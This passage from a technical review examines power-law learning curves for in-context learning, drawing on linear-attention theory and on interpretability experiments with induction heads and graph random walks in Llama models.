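On log-log axes, straight lines through neighbouring points would have exponents of 0.69 between one and 10 shots, 1.55 between 10 and 100, and 1.11 between 100 and 1,000. The exponent settles near 1 only after the behaviour has almost finished changing. Anil and colleagues took much of their data on the personality questions before that point, while the model was still switching answers. The toy model gives little reason to expect a power law in that range.

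The assumption of equal weights also matters. If each shot had 10% less weight than the one after it, the combined weight of all the shots would never exceed ten times that of the most recent one. With c = 10, the start token would keep at least half the attention however long the prompt became, and the curve would flatten far above the floor the toy model predicts.

Measured exponents vary with the task and the model's size. The toy model could accommodate this if it had several heads. Suppose four heads contribute equally, with c = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Their average start-token weight falls from 0.62 at 10 shots to 0.38 at 100 and 0.15 at 1,000, so the exponent is about 0.2 between 10 and 100 shots and 0.4 between 100 and 1,000. It would approach 1 only on prompts much longer than 1,000 shots. However, different choices of c can produce many different curves, so adding heads removes most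 of the toy model's predictive power.

### Tests on real models

Anil and colleagues left tests of the mechanism to future work. No one appears to have measured how quickly a real head's output approaches its limit and compared that rate with the model's learning curve.

The closest test is *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied function vectors, the combined outputs of the heads that carry information about the task. Adding one to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

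They obtained a separate vector for each example by blocking the final token's attention to all the other examples, then tried to reconstruct the full vector as a weighted sum of these. The reconstruction had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, where 1 means the same direction. It also reproduced most of the real vector's effect on behaviour. This is good evidence that the heads combine examples roughly by addition.

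The evidence on equal weights is mixed. The heads favoured recent examples, but on ordinary prompts they still spread attention quite evenly. When some examples fitted several possible tasks, the heads gave more weight to the unambiguous ones. The toy model treats examples as independent, but they affected one another in earlier layers, which changed their weights. Wang and colleagues mostly used three to ten examples, with a small check at 20, so their results can't show how the vector behaves on long prompts.

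The assumption of a single head is clearly false, but this may not matter much. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found across 12 models that few-shot learning depends mainly on multiple function-vector heads. The argument would still hold if all of these heads took averages with similar values of c.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, describe the internal representation of a task in terms of bias and variance, and attention reduces both as examples accumulate. In the toy model, the start token causes the bias and differences between examples cause the variance. But they found that mistakes in later examples disrupt the representation more than mistakes in early ones, so a plain average does not fully describe how the examples combine.

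*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that function vectors in LLaMA-2-7B at successive prompt lengths became more alike as the number of examples rose from four to ten. This is weaker evidence, because an extra example changes an average less when the average already includes more examples, even if it is still far from its limit.

### An exact curve from linear attention

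Linear attention drops the softmax function, which makes the mathematics of some tasks solvable. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) analysed linear regression, where each answer is a sum of d inputs weighted by hidden numbers, plus noise of variance σ².

The one-layer model multiplies each example's inputs by its answer and averages the products to get a noisy estimate of the hidden numbers. It adjusts this estimate with a matrix learned in training and uses the result to predict the answer for new inputs.

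With plentiful and varied training data, the formula derived by Lu and colleagues for the average squared error reduces to

error = σ² + 1 / (1 + n/(d(1 + σ²)))

This is a bounded power law with an exponent of 1. The noise sets the floor, and the curve bends at about d(1 + σ²) examples. The exponent is 1 because the squared error of an average falls in proportion to 1/n, which is also why the varied examples in the NeurIPS derivation give an exponent of 1. Unlike that derivation, the formula covers the whole curve, not just its tail.

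Limited training raises the error floor from σ² to 3σ² when there are twice as many training tasks as dimensions and 2d² training sequences. With fewer tasks than dimensions, the error can grow without limit as the prompt gets longer, though Lu and colleagues attribute this to training without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In other settings the error is lowest at some finite prompt length, so even this simple model can get worse with more examples.

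Each point on the theoretical curve belongs to a different model, trained on prompts of that length. The next table compares these models with a single model trained at four examples per dimension, using data without noise. A model that always guessed zero would have an error of 1.

| Examples per dimension | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model retrained for each length | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
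| Model trained only at 4 | 1.32 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The fixed model has learned to shrink its estimate by 20%, which is the right correction at four examples per dimension but too much on longer prompts. Its error still falls with an exponent of 1, but levels off at 0.04 instead of zero. Language models train on prompts of many lengths, so neither row describes them exactly.

### More layers can remove the power law

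Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, extended the analysis to deep models, in which each layer refines the estimate from the layer before. With unlimited depth and no noise, the error on this task is 1 − n/d until there are as many examples as dimensions, and zero from then on. This is a straight line followed by a flat one. The data are the same as for one layer, so the power law there comes from the limits of a single averaging step. (For one layer, the paper prints an error of 1/(1 + n/d)², but its own loss formula gives 1/(1 + n/d), in agreement with Lu and colleagues.)

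Repeated reasoning can have a similar effect. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) studied a one-layer model that writes down its estimate, reads it back and revises it. With abundant training tasks, the error after unlimited steps is again 1 − n/d until n reaches d. But with half as many examples as dimensions and no noise, additional steps eventually make the estimate worse unless the model was trained on at least six tasks per dimension. With ten tasks per dimension, the error settles at 0.56, compared with 0.50 for unlimited tasks.

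### Data can set the exponent

To get exponents other than 1, Bordelon and colleagues changed the data. In their third setting, the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. They rotate the directions at random for each prompt, so the model can't memorise them during training. The error is then approximately

error ≈ c_t t^(−β/(2+β)) + c_W W^(−νβ) + c_L L^(−β) + c_n n^(−νβ)

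Here t is training time, W is the model's width and L is its depth. (In the original, N is the width and P is the number of examples.) ν describes how quickly the variation shrinks from one direction to the next, and νβ describes how quickly the weaker directions' share of the answer shrinks.

The exponent for prompt length is therefore νβ, a property of the data. Suppose the directions beyond the 100th account for 10% of the variation in the answers, and those beyond the 400th account for 5%. Then νβ is 0.5, and going from 100 to 400 examples halves the last term. The exponent for Zhang and Gilpin's copying rule is also a property of the data.

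Width and depth have separate terms, which act as a floor when only the number of examples changes. As in the double scaling law, the exponent for shots doesn't depend on the model's size, so the formula doesn't explain the growing exponents in the Claude 2.0 family. Bordelon and colleagues derive each term by treating the other three resources as unlimited, so the sum is less certain when several are limited at once.

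If the directions stay the same throughout training, the model learns them and does badly when they change. A curve measured on familiar data could therefore give poor predictions for new data, even on the same kind of task.

### A model with exact training dynamics

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, derived exact formulas for the training of a one-layer linear attention model. The formulas apply to small models and particular sets of training data, whereas Lu and colleagues let the number of dimensions go to infinity. They describe how the weights change during training, not how the model's behaviour changes as a prompt grows.

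With ten dimensions, 100 examples per prompt and ten training prompts, the model memorised its training data and its error on new tasks rose during training. With 100 training prompts, the error fell. Longer prompts consistently gave lower error on new tasks.

Bai and Huang do not derive an exponent for prompt length, but their equations imply one in a simple case. With unlimited training prompts and no regularisation, the smallest possible error for d dimensions and n examples is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error from always guessing zero. For ten dimensions, this is 0.52 with ten examples, 0.10 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. The exponent is again 1, and it comes from the same averaging step.

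### How far these models are from a language model

The solvable models predict numbers, and their formulas give squared error instead of NLL. This affects the exponent, because if an error falls as 1/√n, its square falls as 1/n. The models also train on a single kind of task, so they don't explain how a language model chooses between behaviours it already knows, as it does on the personality questions.

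The predicted exponent for prompt length still needs to be tested with softmax attention. Lu and colleagues trained small softmax transformers and found that the effects of training data and task variety broadly matched their theory, but they kept the prompt at one example per dimension. The softmax experiments that Bordelon and colleagues describe concern depth, and those of Takanami and Pehlevan concern reasoning steps.

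Researchers could train softmax transformers of several sizes on regression data with a known νβ, then measure how each model's error falls as its prompt grows. If the exponent followed νβ and stayed the same across sizes, the theory would have passed a stricter test than fitting a single curve. An exponent that grew with model size would count against the theory.

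## Do experiments inside the model find what the curves assume?

The belief-dynamics model of Bigelow and colleagues assumes that a language model has a starting bias and a growing total of evidence. Researchers have looked for both inside language models, using a task with a simple, known rule. The language model reads a random walk on a hidden graph of words and has to name a valid next word.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk that moved at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting sequence of words. Accuracy here is the total probability the model gives to neighbours of the current word, and N is the number of words in the walk rather than the number of worked examples.

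Accuracy rose slowly at first, then much faster once the walk passed a certain length. Park and colleagues also averaged the model's recent activations for each word and plotted the averages using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid.

Park and colleagues tracked this change with the Dirichlet energy, which sums the squared distances between the average activations of neighbouring words. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. They infer that the model works out the graph first and then uses it to make predictions. If so, the switch in the curve follows a real event inside the model.

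They also moved the activation for the current word to another word's place on the plot. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change, so the plotted directions affect predictions. However, a word's place on the plot also helps to identify the word, so the intervention could have the same effect on a model that has no map of the graph and only looks up what followed each word earlier.

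### Copying without a map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that such a lookup is enough. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which record at each word the word just before it. Together, the two form an induction circuit. In a random walk, any word that has followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so copying it always gives a valid answer.

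Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of chosen heads to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads.

| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing the previous-token heads eliminated the grid pattern, but removing the induction heads did not. Arditi suggests that previous-token heads create the pattern by mixing each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. To check this, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors to it. PCA then showed a clear grid. Arditi acknowledges that this does not explain why the grid appears only after many words, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

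*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) found a larger role for the geometry. Removing the three directions that held the grid pattern lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no noticeable effect. Removing 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing both the heads and the three grid directions lowered it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concluded that the geometry is part of how the copying heads work.

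The random directions are a weak control, though. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so three random directions contain almost none of the differences between the 16 words. A fairer control would remove other directions in which the words differ just as much.

A model may not use even a good internal map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed the walk either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. When the walk was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the prediction. The geometry was about equally good in both cases, but the four open models they tested reliably named a valid next word only when the walk was in the reply. A model that could use its map should still be able to name one after the formatting tokens. Simple copying would produce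 the observed result, because an induction head looks up the current token, which is a formatting token when the walk is in the user's message.

Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule such as "move two steps down the grid". Accuracy was about 40% on the four-by-four grid, but some models scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. Those models could learn the rule but often failed to apply it to a graph they had inferred from a walk.

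*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads that match longer stretches of context and help induction heads choose what to copy. So evidence that a model has learned more than word pairs doesn't rule out induction heads as the mechanism.

### Does the circuit predict the curve?

The copying account explains why accuracy rises and which heads the rise depends on, but it does not predict how accurate the model will be after a given number of words. Neither Arditi nor Ransome derives a curve.

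Park and colleagues calculated two simple copying curves. One assumes perfect copying once the current word has appeared before, and the other requires two earlier appearances. If all V words in the graph are equally likely at every step, the chance that the current word is missing from the previous N words is (1 − 1/V)^N. For 16 words, the formulas give these accuracies:

| Words read | 16 | 50 | 100 |
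|---|---|---|---|
| Copying after one appearance | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Copying after two appearances | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Llama-3.1-8B took about 1,000 words to reach 0.90. On larger graphs, Park and colleagues found that neither copying curve matched the model's accuracy, and on hexagonal graphs the model was generally less accurate than both. They take this as a sign that something other than copying is involved. These results rule out perfect copying, but a circuit that copies weakly at first and more strongly with repetition would also fall below both curves.

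The formula is also inaccurate for walks, which often return to a word they have just left. On the four-by-four grid, a walk returns to its starting word after two steps about a third of the time. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting earlier appearances in the walks themselves. It uses the counts to mark when copying becomes possible, not as an upper limit on what a model could learn about the graph.

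Park and colleagues also found that the transition point grows as a power law in the size of the graph. They suggest that this may happen because the edges seen so far join into one large connected piece, though they call the analogy loose. Copying can also produce a power law. In the formula above, it takes about 2.3V words to have a 90% chance of having seen the current word, and that number grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

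The results of removing heads can't fill this gap. Chance accuracy is about 0.19. Removing the 32 induction heads eliminates about 70% of the model's accuracy above that level, and removing the 32 previous-token heads eliminates about 85%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two kinds of head work in sequence. Predicting the curve would require knowing how strongly the whole circuit responds to each repetition. The single-head derivation attempted something similar for worked examples.

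### A penalty for complex graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues combined curve fitting with experiments on activations. They used the four-by-four grid, which has 24 edges (pairs of neighbours), and a ring of 16 words, which has 16. Each prompt to Llama-3.1-8B interleaved 100-token segments from the two graphs in a chosen ratio. They fitted a version of the belief-dynamics model in which each graph has its own starting bias:

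b = b₀ − λC

C is the graph's complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to list its edges. At four bits per edge, C is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. A positive λ means the model starts with a stronger bias against the more complex graph. Kowalyshyn and colleagues found a positive λ and took it as evidence that the model infers structure, because they expected copying to give a λ near zero.

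With only two graphs, however, λ gives no information beyond the two starting biases. Some λ and b₀ will fit any pair of biases exactly, and λ is positive whenever the grid's bias is lower. If the biases are −6 for the grid and −4 for the ring, for example, λ must be 0.0625 and b₀ must be 0. The sign of λ also depends on how complexity is defined. If C were the longest distance between two words in the graph (six steps on the grid and eight on the ring), the same biases would give a negative λ.

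Copying could also make the grid slower to learn. A walk can cross an edge in either direction, so the grid has 48 possible transitions and the ring has 32. In 480 steps, each transition appears about ten times on the grid and 15 times on the ring. If copying strengthens each time a transition is repeated, the model will learn the ring sooner even if it has no preference for simple graphs. The fitted formula has a separate rate of evidence for each graph, which should account for some of this effect, but rates and starting biases are hard to separate.

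Adding more 16-word graphs would not solve the problem, because C would always be four times the number of edges. A better test would compare a regular and an irregular graph with the same number of edges, using a measure of complexity that gives the regular one a shorter description.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that the model switched to the grid later when more of the prompt came from the ring, and they argue that copying can't explain this. But replacing half of the grid text with ring text halves the number of grid transitions available to copy, so a copying circuit would need a prompt about twice as long to switch.

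In the condition where both graphs used the same words, the fitted b₀ stopped at −15, the lowest value the search allowed. Kowalyshyn and colleagues warn that this may have made λ too small, but it could also make λ positive when its true value is zero. If both biases were really −20, a fit with b₀ stuck at −15 could get close to them only by making λ positive. For example, a λ of 0.0625 would give −21 for the grid and −19 for the ring.

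### What the interventions changed

The internal measurements give mixed support to the idea that the model infers structure. Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured the normalised Dirichlet energy, which should fall as the activations come to resemble the graph. It rose from 0.785 on short prompts to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens, an increase smaller than the stated uncertainty. They nevertheless write that geometry and behaviour "move together".

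Kowalyshyn and colleagues' PCA plots are more interesting because they show both shapes, each in different components, when the prompt mixed the two graphs equally. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. However, PCA always produces perpendicular components, so finding the shapes in perpendicular directions is not in itself evidence against copying. Applying Arditi's mixing rule to the same walks would show whether the rule can produce both shapes.

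For activation patching, they paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended in the same word. They ran the ring prompt but replaced the activation at its final position with the one from the grid prompt. They then measured how far the model's preference shifted towards grid neighbours over ring neighbours, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the same preference as on the grid prompt).

| Layer | 16 | 26 | 30 |
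|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching | 0.598 | 0.860 | 0.987 |

The result at layer 30 is almost guaranteed, because only one layer remains and the final position alone determines the prediction. The result at layer 16 is more informative because it shows that, halfway through the model, the final position already carries much of what determines the preference.

Patching in the later layers also made the model favour grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues present this as evidence against simple copying within that prompt. But the transplanted activation came from a grid prompt of 1,400 tokens, in which each transition would have appeared about 29 times on average, so it could carry words that the model had copied within the grid prompt. A stronger test would leave a connection out of both prompts and check whether the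 model still predicts it.

The steering vector was the average activation on grid prompts minus the average on ring prompts. Adding five times this vector to new ring prompts recovered 0.449 of the difference in preference. Random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the causal effect is specific to this direction. At positive strengths, the effect was nearly proportional to steering strength, which is consistent with treating steering as a shift in log-odds. Steering by the same amount in the opposite direction had less than half the effect, at −0.192.

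Adding the vector once applies the actual average difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it recovered only 0.087. Most of what patching transferred must therefore be specific to the individual prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues similarly conclude that the model has both a general signal for the type of graph and more detailed information about particular connections. They think copying and inference work in parallel. That is possible, but these experiments don't show that the general signal is either the starting bias or the accumulated evidence in their formula.

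### An internal state that tracks a distribution

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of an internal state that resembles a belief. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution. As the mean or the spread varied, the model's activations lay along smooth curves. Linear classifiers could identify from the activations which of nine means the distribution had, with 99% accuracy in the last layer.

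This state does not follow Bayes' theorem for a fixed source. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, and its predicted spread returned to the correct value after about 300 more numbers. A Bayesian who assumed a fixed source would still predict a mean of only about 392 at that point. The model gives old evidence much less weight than that Bayesian would, as Gupta and colleagues found with coin tosses. An activation can therefore encode what a model currently expects without encoding the posterior that a particular formula assumes.

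The curved shape also matters for steering. When Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions became too spread out around the halfway point. Moving them along the curve kept the spread closer to its correct value. Over larger distances, steering in a single direction may therefore change more than the one quantity in the belief-dynamics formula.

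### Strong induction heads that do little

One way to explain a fitted rate of learning would be to measure the strength of a model's induction heads. Researchers usually do this by showing the model a random sequence twice and recording how much each head attends to the token it should copy.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether strengthening this signature improves in-context learning. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, either alone or with short sequences to copy. Models of the same size used the same amount of computation. At the two smaller sizes, the copying sequences made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number, but they did not consistently improve few-shot performance.

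At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on 19 short tasks that test learning from examples, and its induction activity also peaked earlier and higher. The evidence that induction activity and performance don't always match therefore comes mainly from the smaller models.

Removing heads gave a more useful measure. Without its strongest induction heads, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text lost 19.5% of its score on these tasks, compared with 8.7–14.5% for the three versions trained with extra sequences. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra training created redundant heads, so no single head mattered as much. But the measurements are noisy. In the smallest model trained on natural text, removing random heads raised the score by 17%.

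Kapl and colleagues provide some support for measuring heads by their contribution. They studied models that reuse layers, either by duplicating trained layers to deepen the network or by running the same layers repeatedly. In their main comparison, these models gained more from context than a standard model did and lost more when the researchers removed their induction heads.

### What would anchor a fitted parameter?

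A fitted parameter is anchored if a quantity measured inside the model, independently of the curve, predicts the parameter's value. None of these studies has anchored a parameter. Kowalyshyn and colleagues came closest, but they patched and steered at 1,400 tokens, well after the switch at around 200, and they did not use the results to predict any parameter of their curve.

The evidence rate γ may be the easiest parameter to test first. Suppose a graph has b = −4, γ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, so the model switches after 100 words. If the induction circuit supplies the evidence, and its effect on the log-odds is linear, halving its contribution should halve γ and leave b unchanged. The model would then switch after 400 words. If b changed instead, the circuit would not be doing what the formula assumes.

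Arditi's results suggest this test could be informative. Without the strongest induction heads, accuracy was lower but kept rising with context, which resembles the effect of a smaller γ. Accuracy levelled off without the previous-token heads, which resembles the effect of a lower final level. Fitting the formula to these curves would show which parameters changed.

Researchers could also try to predict the steering coefficient *a*, using the steering vector and the model's weights to calculate how far the vector should shift the log-odds, and then compare the result with the fitted value.

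A stricter test would be to predict γ and the transition point for a new graph before measuring its curve. To make this prediction, researchers could first use several other graphs to learn how γ relates to the amount each repeated transition increases the induction heads' contribution to the log-odds. The prediction would also have to beat one based only on the number of words in the graph, since Park and colleagues found that graph size already predicts much of when the switch occurs.
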